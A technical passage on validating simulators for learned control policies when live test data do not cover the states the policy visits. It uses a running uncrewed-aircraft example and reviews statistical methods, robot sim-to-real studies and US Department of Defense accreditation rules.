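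In another experiment, Khan and colleagues used records of clicks on Yahoo news articles. For one policy, 16.8% of cases had no overlap with the data. Assuming L = 1 made the interval 73.5% narrower than using the range alone. Filling the gap with a model's predictions overestimated the policy's value. They could check this because the full data set included the missing cases.

Engineers may also have reason to believe that the error never falls as speed or angle increases. This would make F's error at least 0.20 and the average at least 0.110. Adding the limit of 0.25 on changes would put the average between 0.110 and 0.122. The current table fits this assumption, but a reliable finding that the simulator is more accurate in cell C than in cell B would refute it.

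*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) similarly estimates upper and lower limits for an unknown function. With unlimited data, the limits coincide within the data's support and differ only outside it. Such limits become less useful as the number of variables grows, because most states are then far from every measurement.

### Modelling the discrepancy statistically

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the error can change but doesn't say which changes are likely. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a statistical model in 2001 that does. In its simplest form, it is

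measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where θ stands for the simulator's adjustable parameters and δ(x) for its discrepancy, the amount by which reality differs from the simulator even with the best parameters. The discrepancy is usually given a Gaussian process prior. This means the analyst assumes, before seeing any data, that it averages zero and takes similar values at similar inputs. The live points then update this assumption, which gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty at every state, including those in cell F.

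*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) tested this model on a deliberately simple problem, which *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) summarises. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes work equals βx, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

If the analyst ignores the discrepancy, unlimited data between x = 0.1 and x = 4 give β = 0.565 with no remaining uncertainty. The simulator then predicts 3.39 units of work at x = 6, where the machine delivers 3.00, and 11.3 at x = 20, where the machine delivers 6.5.

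Adding a Gaussian process makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. More data between 0 and 4 don't improve the prediction at x = 6, which is still acceptable, but predictions get worse at higher x. Far from the data, there is no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction returns to that of the calibrated simulator. In cell F, that would amount to assuming that the simulator is right, which is also the assumption behind leaving F out in importance weighting. The Gaussian process at least adds a wide margin of uncertainty, but O'Hagan warns that it may still not be wide enough.

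This happens because many combinations of the parameters θ and the discrepancy δ(x) fit the data equally well. Whatever value the analyst picks for θ, some δ(x) accounts for the difference between the model and reality. With unlimited data, the analyst could learn reality exactly within the range of the data, but not the true θ or the discrepancy outside that range.

O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of extrapolating correctly. For example, an analyst who knows that friction never adds work can require the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort grows. But the analyst also needs such knowledge for the region outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

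Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, report a success with stronger constraints. They divide the discrepancy into a part that remains when the physical parameters are correct, a part proportional to the error in those parameters, and a remainder. To separate these, they fix the average of the first part over chosen regions, by default at zero, and require the remainder to average zero over the same regions. At temperatures far above those in the training data, their method predicted the behavior of mirrors for chip-making machines much more accurately than existing methods did. Its success depends on the fixed averages being roughly right, so choosing them requires knowledge of the system.

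To test a discrepancy model, engineers can hold back their most extreme flights, fit the model to the rest and see whether it predicts the results they held back. A failed prediction would refute the model's assumptions, while a successful one would support extrapolating a similar distance beyond the data, though not across a change in the physics further out.

### Relying on physical law and tested components

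Engineers often trust an aircraft simulator in new conditions because it uses Newton's laws, which also hold in cell F. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, set out when this reasoning works. Many simulators combine a highly reliable theory, such as conservation of momentum, with less reliable "embedded models" that supply whatever the theory leaves open. In their notation,

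R(u, τ; r) = 0, with τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ).

Here R is the reliable theory, u the system's state and r the conditions of the whole problem. The theory requires a quantity τ, which the embedded model τₘ computes from u, the model's own conditions s and the model's parameters θ. Engineers can use the simulator for new values of r if the embedded model stays within the range of s where they have calibrated and tested it.

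For the aircraft, one embedded model gives the lift coefficient, which converts air density, speed and wing area into lift. If this coefficient depends only on the angle of attack, the flights in cells D and E have already tested it at 14 degrees. The embedded model has therefore been tested for the conditions in cell F, even though no flight has covered that cell.

This argument can also predict the error in F. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a fixed error in the coefficient produces 2.25 times as much error in the force at 60 metres per second as at 40, and four times as much at 80. If the error score rises in proportion, the 0.10 in cell D implies 0.225 in E, close to the measured 0.20, and 0.40 in F. The policy's average error would then be 0.140, which is above the limit of 0.122 from the smoothness assumption, so at least one of the two arguments must be wrong.

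A wind-tunnel test at 14 degrees and 80 metres per second could refute the physical argument by showing that the wing bends at high speed or that the airflow separates at a different angle. Speed would then be one of the embedded model's own conditions, so F would be outside its tested range.

Oliver and colleagues also put the statistical discrepancy inside the embedded model rather than on the simulator's final output. An error in the lift coefficient then carries through to every quantity that depends on lift, including ones nobody has measured. After calibrating the model and comparing it with data, they use sensitivity analysis to check whether the tests exercised the parts that matter for the prediction. They demonstrate the process on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a far simpler system than an aircraft.

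Engineers can also test components separately and combine the results. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, use such tests to estimate an upper limit on the failure probability of a whole product, without any measurements of the assembled system:

1. Limit how far the real inputs to the first component can differ from the simulated ones.
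2. Among all distributions of real inputs within that limit, find the one that takes the component's real output furthest from the simulated output.
3. Use that distance as the limit for the next component's inputs, and continue to the final output.
4. Find the highest failure probability that is compatible with the last limit.

Component tests can save a lot of work. Reeb and colleagues note that showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about a million runs of the real system. Bench tests can also create conditions that would be dangerous in flight. For example, a rig can load a control surface as heavily as fast flight at a high angle would.

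But testing components doesn't solve the problem of missing data. Nobody knows how a component responds to inputs it has never received, so the search in step 2 covers only reweighted versions of the measured inputs. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction turns an exact bound into an estimate. If the bench tests never included the loads of cell F, the component data have the same gap as the aircraft data.

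The assembled system may also have connections that the model lacks. For example, vibration from separated airflow might disturb the sensor that measures the angle of attack, even if the wing and the sensor each passed their own tests. The method also requires signals to flow in one direction, but in an aircraft they form a loop, because the controller moves a surface, which changes the airflow and so the next sensor reading. Analysts could treat each time step as a new set of components, but the limits would probably widen with each step.

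Component evidence is therefore most convincing when engineers understand the connections well and the bench tests cover the inputs that each component will receive in F. If full flights failed more often than the calculated limit, by more than chance could explain, at least one of these assumptions would be wrong.

### Limits that widen where data run out

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose the next state comes from the same distribution as the 200 live points. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 errors. Because this error is unknown, the analyst counts it as infinite and sets the limit at the smallest value with at least 90% of the 201 errors at or below it. The next error is within this limit at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of errors.

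Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to importance weights. Each live point xᵢ gets a probability proportional to its weight w(xᵢ), and the infinite error gets

p∞(x) = w(x) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)),

where x is the new state. As *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states, the limit is infinite exactly when the measured errors together have less probability than the required confidence. At 90% confidence, this happens when p∞(x) is above 0.10. The weights in the running example add up to 170, which gives:

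| Cell of the new state | Weight | Probability of the infinite error | Limit at 90% | Limit at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.006 | Finite | Finite |
| D | 2.5 | 0.014 | Finite | Finite |
| E | 12.5 | 0.068 | Finite | Infinite |
| F | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The errors here can't exceed 1, so if the limit is infinite, the error could be anything from 0 to 1, as in the worst-case bound. Cell E has live points, but too few for a finite limit at 95%. The theorem requires support, so it doesn't apply to a policy that visits F. The last row instead shows what happens as the share of live points in F shrinks towards zero.

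Inaccurate weights can hide the warning. The overly smooth model described earlier gave cells E and F the same weight, 20. The live points' weights then add up to 200, so the infinite error gets a probability of 20/220, or 0.091. Because this is below 0.1, the 90% limit in cell F becomes finite even though cell F has no measurements.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they shifted the distribution of the inputs, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

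In about 2% of cases, one of their classifiers assigned a probability of 1 to a point coming from the shifted data, which made the point's weight infinite. They capped the probabilities at 0.99 to avoid this. The cap was reasonable because they had built the shifted data from the same measurements, so they knew the original data covered it. In validation, the same cap could remove the only sign that the policy visits states with no validation data.

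*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds only on average, not at every input. A 90% limit could fail every time in a cell that receives a tenth of the visits and still meet the guarantee. If new flights exceed the limit much more often than one time in ten, either the weights are wrong or the same recorded state no longer gives the same distribution of errors.

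Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the error at each visited state from the k closest live points. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024) studied these methods for maps in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*. For example, scientists might have sea temperatures from boats and buoys but need to know a forecast's accuracy on a regular grid. They ask whether an estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true average error as measurements fill the region more densely.

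They prove that the plain average isn't always consistent, because it ignores where the predictions are needed. Using only the nearest measurement can fail too. If there is a single place of interest, the estimate always depends on one noisy value. In fact, any rule that chooses k only from the number of measurements can fail. Their own method looks at the actual distances and chooses k to minimise

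L · ρₖ + β · ‖w‖,

which limits the error of the estimate at a chosen level of confidence. Here ρₖ is the largest distance from any visited state to its kth nearest live point, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the live points. For errors between 0 and 1, β is about 1.36 at 95% confidence. A larger k reduces noise but brings in more distant points.

With the rescaled distances used earlier, the closest live points to cell F are the four in cell E. Setting k = 4 therefore gives F an estimated error of 0.20 and the policy an average error of 0.110. With k = 8, the estimates for E and F also include points from cells where the simulator is more accurate, and the average falls to 0.069, which is lower than the 0.080 obtained by assuming no error in F.

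If the error can change by 0.25 between neighbouring speeds, the first term of the limit is 0.25 for k = 4. The second term is 0.28, mostly because only four live points represent 40% of the visits. The true average could therefore be as high as 0.64, far above the worst-case figure of 0.230, which left out sampling noise.

L is usually unknown, so Burt and colleagues replace it with 1 when choosing k. This is enough for consistency, but the formula no longer gives a reliable limit if the true L is larger than 1. They add that extrapolation far from the data needs separate treatment. Their consistency result assumes that measurements eventually fill the whole region, which for the aircraft would mean flying in F.

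In their experiments, the plain average substantially underestimated a model's errors on London flat prices, while the nearest-neighbour methods did reasonably well. The validation data included 21,179 London sales, so the problem was proportions, not missing support. For wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, only the method with an adaptive k did well. For air temperature in five American cities, the plain average was slightly better.

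### Narrowing the claim or the policy

An authority can also leave out cell F and accredit the simulator only for cells A to E, where the average error per visit is 0.094. But if visits are independent, 80% of ten-step missions enter F, so this accreditation would cover few complete missions. A cautious analyst could count every run that enters F as a failure, much as Kearns and Singh gave no reward outside the known states. The predicted success rate would then not depend on the simulator's accuracy in F, but it could be no higher than 20%.

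Alternatively, developers can change the policy. During training, they can subtract a penalty from the score for each visit to an uncovered cell. The policy will still enter F when the simulated benefit exceeds the penalty. If its share of visits to F fell from 0.15 to 0.02, the worst-case interval would be 0.02 wide. A hard restriction overrides any action that would take the simulated aircraft into F.

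*DOLCE* notes that choosing a policy the data can support may be desirable, but that evaluating it isn't the same as evaluating the original policy. The restricted policy has a new visited-state distribution, because the time it used to spend in F has to go somewhere:

| Where the visits to cell F go | New share of visits in cell E | Average error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell C, by keeping the angle low | 0.25 | 0.085 | 46 |
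| All other cells, in proportion | 0.29 | 0.094 | 37 |
| Cell E, by slowing down | 0.40 | 0.110 | 23 |

To find out which row is closest, engineers must run the restricted policy in the simulator and count its visits again. If the policy slows down before pulling up, its validation relies even more on the four live points in cell E. Retraining also gives the policy another opportunity to exploit simulator errors in that cell.

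The restriction can also create new gaps. Suppose the override pushes the nose down sharply whenever a fast aircraft approaches a high angle. It does this in cell C, which has 40 live points, but if the test pilots made only gentle movements there, no measurement shows how the aircraft responds to a sharp one. The override also can't control gusts, so the real aircraft may still end up in F even if the simulated one never does.

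Using the same live points to choose the restriction and to evaluate the new policy also tends to bias the evaluation. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift assumes a new distribution that doesn't depend on the data already collected. If engineers keep only the cells where the measured error happened to be low, those cells will tend to look more accurate than they are. They can reduce this bias by choosing the permitted cells from the test plan before seeing the errors, or by collecting new live points for the restricted policy.

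## Can real trials of the policy itself replace coverage state by state?

A tester might object that the obvious experiment is to fly the policy and see how it does. Real runs visit states in the right proportions by construction, so their results need no importance weights. The tester also doesn't have to choose cells, scale distances or guess how quickly the simulator's error changes.

In the running example, if the simulated shares of visits are right, 50 real missions of 10 steps each would produce about 125 live points in cell E, which now has four, and 75 in cell F, which has none. If the aircraft completed all 50 missions, the engineers could also be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 94%. By comparison, when the simulator predicted a 95% success rate, the simulation lemma guaranteed a real rate of only 15%, even with F's error counted as zero.

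If a policy has no failures in n independent runs, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, gives the limit as 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50. It adds that runs may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator. If some runs fail, estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs in the worst case, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands. *PhAIL* (2026) found that 13 recent papers on real robots typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and that none reported confidence intervals.

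If someone intervenes during real runs, the data no longer match the states the policy would visit on its own. Suppose a safety pilot takes over whenever the aircraft approaches a high angle of attack at high speed. The 50 missions would then contain no data from cell F, for the same reason the original flight tests had none.

### What fifty successful flights leave unknown

Suppose the policy meets a certain state in 1% of its runs. The chance that 50 runs all miss it is

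0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605.

If an aircraft enters a state in 1% of runs, it takes 299 runs to bring the chance of never entering it below 5%. Even a run that reaches the state may not reveal the problem. If the aircraft crashes in one of every five runs that enter the state, such crashes occur in 0.2% of all runs, and 50 runs have a 90% chance of containing no such crash.

The rare state can change the success rate by at most one percentage point, so an authority that cares only about the average can reasonably ignore it. But it matters to an authority deciding whether to fly thousands of missions over a town, since a crash rate of 0.2% means two crashes per thousand missions.

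The result also applies only to the starting conditions that the engineers sampled. Fifty missions in calm air give little evidence of how the policy handles gusts, and fifty missions flown over five days sample only five days of weather. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly argues that, for robots that have to handle unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tried matters, not the number of runs.

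Retraining causes a further problem, because the 50 missions measured the success rate of the old policy. A programme that retrains every month would need 50 new flights every month to measure each new policy the same way. Engineers can instead reuse the steps recorded in the old missions as validation data, but they then have to measure how well those steps cover the states the new policy visits.

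### Combining real runs with simulated ones

Engineers can stretch a small number of real runs by pairing them with simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few true measurements to correct many predictions. The design has four steps:

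1. Draw n + N starting conditions at random from the distribution of interest.
2. Recreate each one in the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose n of them at random and run the real policy in those as well.
4. Correct the simulated average by the average gap between the real and simulated results in the n pairs.

The estimate of the policy's real average score is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ,

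where Yᵢ is the real score in condition i and fᵢ the simulated one. The first sum runs over the pairs and the second over all the simulated runs. For example, suppose the simulated aircraft completes 95% of 1,000 missions. In the 50 that the engineers also fly, the simulator predicts 96% and the real aircraft manages 82%. The estimate is then 0.95 − 0.14 = 0.81.

This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, because any constant overestimate in the simulated scores appears in both sums and cancels. A poor simulator only widens the interval. With many simulated runs, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on how much the gap Yᵢ − fᵢ varies from pair to pair, so the simulator helps only if the gap varies less than the real scores do.

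Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up and places toy kitchen items. They had about 120 real objects and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They measured how well one policy, trained to pick up only a tomato, handled the other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated scores and no extra simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over a quarter more of them. Each of the 60 real scores was an average over five starting positions, so the experiment took 300 runs of the arm.

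They also tested π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, once with objects in any of four positions and once without the hardest position.

| Policy | Real average | Simulated average, same cases | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
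| π₀, three positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the simulator was useless for this purpose, even though its average was within about five points of the real one. The policy almost always succeeded in reality, and the simulator didn't predict which of the few hard cases would fail. *Sim2Val* (2025) had a similar result with a four-legged robot, using a related estimator that gives the simulator less weight when it correlates poorly with reality. In 200 pairs the correlation was 0.07, and adding the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%.

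Badithela and colleagues caution that the same real starting condition can lead to different outcomes on different tries, so even a good simulator can't predict every run. They also note that more simulation helps only up to a point. With 60 pairs, the interval for π₀ stopped shrinking within 5,000 simulated runs. The guarantee assumes that the conditions are independent draws from one distribution. Their experiments only approximated this because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they took the extra simulated objects from a separate online library.

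In the reported results, that substitution lowers the estimate. With four positions, π₀ averaged 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects, so the formula gives about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. The library objects were probably somewhat harder, so the estimate describes a different mix of objects from the one used in the real trials.

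The correction is an average over the pairs, so it gives no specific information about a state that none of them reached. A state that occurs in 1% of runs would appear in about 10 of 1,000 simulated missions. If none of the 50 real missions entered it, the engineers would have no evidence about whether the simulator was right in those 10.

### Do simulators rank policies correctly?

Most paired tests in robotics address the easier question of whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Researchers usually report two measures. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. To compute it, researchers take the largest real difference in score between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the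 wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies. An MMRV of zero means that the simulator never puts a worse policy ahead of a better one.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs. It tested three policies on seven tasks under five kinds of change, such as different camera angles or object positions. Real and simulated scores were strongly correlated overall and under each kind of change, with p-values below 0.001. A p-value that low rules out a correlation of zero but doesn't show that the simulated scores are accurate.

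*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later retested REALM and two other simulators with five policies and 1,115 real runs. REALM did best, with an average r of 0.785 and an MMRV of 0.030. How well simulated and real results agreed depended heavily on what the researchers changed. VLA-Arena, one of the other simulators, ranked the policies in the same order as the real runs when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. These figures are rough because they come from only five policies, but they are a reason not to assume that agreement in tested conditions extends to untested ones.

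### High correlation with large errors

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from single videos. Across seven tasks and five policies, with 25 runs per policy and task, the average r was 0.911 and the average MMRV 0.018. Their detailed results show how little these measures can say about absolute success rates:

| Task | Real success rates | Simulated success rates | r | MMRV | Average error |
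|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | 0.883 | 0 | 47 points |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 48%, 60%, 32% | 4%, 20%, 0% | 0.915 | 0 | 39 points |
| Put a marker in a cup | 40%, 92%, 28%, 88%, 88% | 40%, 88%, 28%, 88%, 80% | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 points |

In the first row, the simulator predicted that a policy would fail two times in three, and in reality it never failed. The correlation r is still high because multiplying all the simulated scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change it. If a simulator reported half of every real success rate, r would be 1. MMRV uses only the order of the simulated scores, so these changes wouldn't affect it either.

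A correlation based on three policies is also weak evidence. If the real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would have an absolute value of at least 0.883 about 31% of the time.

Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on their three hardest tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. They then compared success on the rest of the simulated task with success on the whole real one. Starting partway could help show which step a policy struggles with, but the comparison is between two different tasks, so the higher correlation doesn't mean the simulator became more accurate.

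A high correlation between simulated and real success rates may be enough for choosing between policies. But accreditation usually involves a threshold, such as completing 90% of missions, so the absolute rate matters. Engineers can't apply one standard correction, because simulators err in both directions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a simulator that generates video predicted lower success rates than the real ones for eight versions of a policy, though the correlation was strong. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that several video-based simulators often overestimated success. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the error grew with the policy's skill. Measured against a conventional simulator standing in for reality, one simulator had a correlation of r = 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

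### What the robot trials say about uncovered states

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a video-based simulator on about 600 recordings of a real robot for each task. They compared simulated and real scores for four types of policy on four tasks and found strong correlations, with slightly higher scores in simulation on three of the tasks. For each task they used 20 starting configurations sampled from the simulator's training distribution, so every run began where the simulator had data, though some policies may have left the recorded situations later in a run. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about covered states but very little about others.

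REALM's comparison is closer to a test of new conditions, because it took place in a scene the researchers hadn't used before. But they modelled that scene specially for the comparison, and had already tuned the simulated arm's friction and inertia to recordings from the same type of robot. The comparison therefore involved new objects and camera views but familiar arm mechanics.

A correct success rate can also hide errors about when a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduced drops in a policy's success rate between pairs of similar scenes, for example when an object had moved. On one set of tasks, 95.2% of the simulators' responses understated the change. All seven, including the one that tracked success rates best, were also poor at predicting the stage of a task at which different policies would fail. The paper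 compared them with a conventional simulator, so they could match reality better or worse than these figures suggest.

Robot arm trials are also much easier to repeat than flight tests. Researchers can do hundreds of real runs because an arm that drops a cup can try again a minute later, whereas an aircraft that stalls may crash.

Engineers who want real evidence about a rare state can set up missions that lead into it. Badithela and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, concentrating real trials where the simulator and reality differ most. In the example where the policy meets a state in 1% of its runs and crashes in one of every five of those, ten missions arranged to enter the state would have only an 11% chance of showing no crash, compared with 90% for 50 ordinary missions. The engineers would have to give those ten missions a combined weight of 1% in any estimate of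 average performance. They would also have to check that the aircraft enters the state much as the policy would on its own.

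## What do US defence rules ask about coverage?

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, sets the policy for accrediting simulators for specific purposes. Accreditation follows verification, which checks that a simulator matches its developers' design, and validation, which compares it with the real world.

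The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, sets out who accredits simulators for each kind of test. Operational test agencies accredit simulators for operational tests, which examine how well a system works in realistic missions. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attacks and how much damage its weapons do, and the organisations that run these tests accredit the simulators for them. For programmes under the Pentagon's test oversight, accreditation must come before the simulated runs whose results count, unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation grants a waiver.

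The instruction took effect in September 2024 and the manual that December. Two guidebooks from 2025 recommend methods but don't require them. The department planned to keep revising both guidebooks, so programmes should check for later editions.

### Live data across the envelope

Manual 5000.102 requires each validation plan to describe how far live data will cover the part of the operational envelope that the simulator will explore. The plan must also list the conditions testers will vary and any influential ones they will hold fixed or leave out. In the running example, the plan would have to disclose that no flight will enter cell F. If gusts affect the results but the simulator leaves them out, the plan would have to disclose that too.

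The manual sets no minimum level of coverage. It tells programmes to match live and simulated conditions over as much of the operational space as possible, and to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation. The accreditation authority decides at the start how much uncertainty is acceptable for the intended use.

Programmes have to calculate statistically in advance how many live points are enough. They can use a power analysis, for example, which estimates how many runs it takes to detect an effect of a given size. In an example from the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on modeling and simulation, testing a system that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles takes about 34 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, if the effects are twice as large as the random variation. But the calculation leaves out effects that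 depend on three or more factors, so a programme could do enough runs and still have no data for a combination that its policy often visits.

The manual allows, but doesn't require, the authority to refuse accreditation in a region with no live data. Programmes can offer other evidence, including sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulator, expert review, tests of separate components, and physical law. Sensitivity analysis measures how a simulator's outputs change when its inputs change. It can show whether an error in cell F would change the predicted success rate, but not whether there is an error, because it uses no real measurements. Comparison with a more detailed simulator is better evidence only if there is good reason to trust that simulator in cell F.

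Validation reports must estimate two kinds of uncertainty, even for conditions where no live comparison is possible. Statistical uncertainty, such as the standard error of 0.026 in the running example, shrinks as samples accumulate. Non-statistical uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors, such as the one in cell F, and more samples of the same kind don't reduce it. The modeling guidebook notes that analysts usually express this lack of knowledge as an interval with no probabilities attached. The range from 0.080 to 0.230 for the policy's average error is an interval of this kind.

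The manual also requires programmes to keep refining their simulators with new live data, which uses up validation data. Suppose the engineers adjust the simulator to match the four live points in cell E. Because of the ban on reusing such data, they can no longer use those points to validate the simulator. The share of the policy's visits in cells with validation data then falls from 85% to 60%, even though the simulator has probably improved.

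### Where to put the test points

Both Manual 5000.102 and the modeling guidebook recommend space-filling designs, which spread test points over the whole range of conditions. The guidebook recommends them mainly for running simulators that always give the same output for the same input, since repeating a run would then add nothing. It describes five types:

| Design | How it places the points | Main limitation |
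|---|---|---|
| Maximin | As far apart as possible | Points can line up, which wastes runs if a factor turns out not to matter |
| Latin hypercube | One point in each row and column of a grid | Can leave large areas empty unless combined with another rule |
| Sliced Latin hypercube | A separate Latin hypercube for each category, such as calm or gusty air | Can't exclude forbidden combinations |
| Fast flexible filling | At the centres of clusters of random points | Depends on the constraints that the designer enters |
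| MaxPro | Far apart, even after dropping some factors | Can't exclude forbidden combinations |

A Latin hypercube can have complete one-way coverage, with points at every speed and every angle of attack, and still put them all along a diagonal, with none in fast flight at a low angle or slow flight at a high one.

The guidebook's rule of thumb is at least ten simulator runs per factor, so two factors such as speed and angle of attack need at least 20 in total. Adding a category for calm or gusty air doubles the minimum to 40. The guidebook calls these numbers a starting point because a simulator whose output changes sharply needs more runs.

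Spreading live points evenly would also help when nobody yet knows which policy will fly. With 200 points spread over the six cells, each cell would have about 33, and the effective sample size for the current policy would be about 175 instead of 37. Any later policy could visit a cell at most six times as often as that cell appears in the data. This limit applies only to variables in the design, so here it wouldn't cover differences in control movements.

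Constraints can remove the protection. Fast flexible filling lets designers exclude combinations that the plan for using the system rules out, such as the guidebook's example of high speed at low altitude. If the plan for the uncrewed aircraft ruled out fast flight at a high angle of attack, the design would put no points in cell F. Human pilots might follow such a plan, but a learned policy will do so only if its training or software makes it. Engineers should therefore check whether the policy visits any excluded combination in simulation.

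### A single score for validity

The modeling guidebook also recommends model validation levels, the framework that includes the scope coverage score described earlier. A level is a number from 0 to 9 that combines scope coverage with the authority of the referent and the simulator's fidelity to it. For each combination of inputs, fidelity is

f = exp[ −½ ((x̄ₘ − x̄ᵣ)/sᵣ)² ] · exp[ −(sₘ − sᵣ)²/(sₘ sᵣ) ],

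where x̄ₘ and x̄ᵣ are the average simulated and real results, and sₘ and sᵣ measure how much each varies, with an allowance for the resolution of the data. If both vary equally and their averages differ by one unit of that variation, fidelity is 0.61. If they differ by two, it is 0.14.

A simulator's level can't exceed that of its best referent, so with only flight tests as referents it can reach at most level 8. A level of 5.1 would mean the simulator is slightly more trustworthy than data from a laboratory-scale version of the system.

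The guidebook suggests using the levels to track changes in the referent data, the intended use or the simulator. Retraining a policy changes none of these unless the programme also rewrites the intended use, so the level would stay the same even if the new policy spent most of its time in cell F. A single combined number also makes an empty region harder to notice, though the framework allows analysts to report coverage separately.

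### Coverage for AI and autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to define what counts as adequate testing. It gives two examples of suitable metrics. One measures how similar the test data are to the training data, since a test set of near-copies of training examples reveals little about performance on new cases. The other checks which combinations of features in the operational environment also appear in a dataset, much like combinatorial coverage.

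Both metrics assess the data used to test an AI model, not to validate a simulator. Those data can be entirely synthetic, even in the independent test set, which testers withhold from the developers. The second metric would come close to measuring visited-state coverage if testers replaced the operational environment with the states the policy visits and the dataset with the live points.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator. The department planned to extend it once test procedures for other kinds of AI had matured. Manual 5000.102 does cover the simulator if it supplies official test results in place of required live data.

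The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) discusses coverage of a "state space", by which it means the input conditions of a simulation. Most of its examples are surroundings, such as weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and teammates, which can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Such a list can omit an aircraft's angle of attack, just as a list of surfaces omitted the delivery vehicle's slides.

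Because there are so many combinations, the guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap simulations first. Testers then use the results to choose conditions for fewer, more realistic tests, skipping cases where the system is already known to fail or succeed easily. If the realistic tests disagree with the simulations, the testers fix the simulator and repeat the earlier runs.

The weakness of this approach is that testers rely partly on the simulator to decide where to check it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the aircraft flies easily through cell F, testers might skip that cell, and then no realistic test would reveal the error. They can reduce this risk by reserving some live tests for frequently visited states without validation data, whatever the simulated outcome.

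Hazard analysis can also suggest conditions that a list of surroundings leaves out. The guidebook describes an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a neural network, that a team analysed between its mandatory safety reviews and its flight tests. The team found that simultaneous control inputs on several axes could be hazardous and that the software meant to keep the aircraft within safe limits was inadequate. It identified 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

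### The policy's own states and retraining

The rules in the two manuals and the instruction are about conditions of use, which programmes can list before a policy exists. They don't require programmes to measure how well validation data cover the states that a particular trained policy visits, and the guidebooks' advice on coverage and simulator validation doesn't include such a measure.

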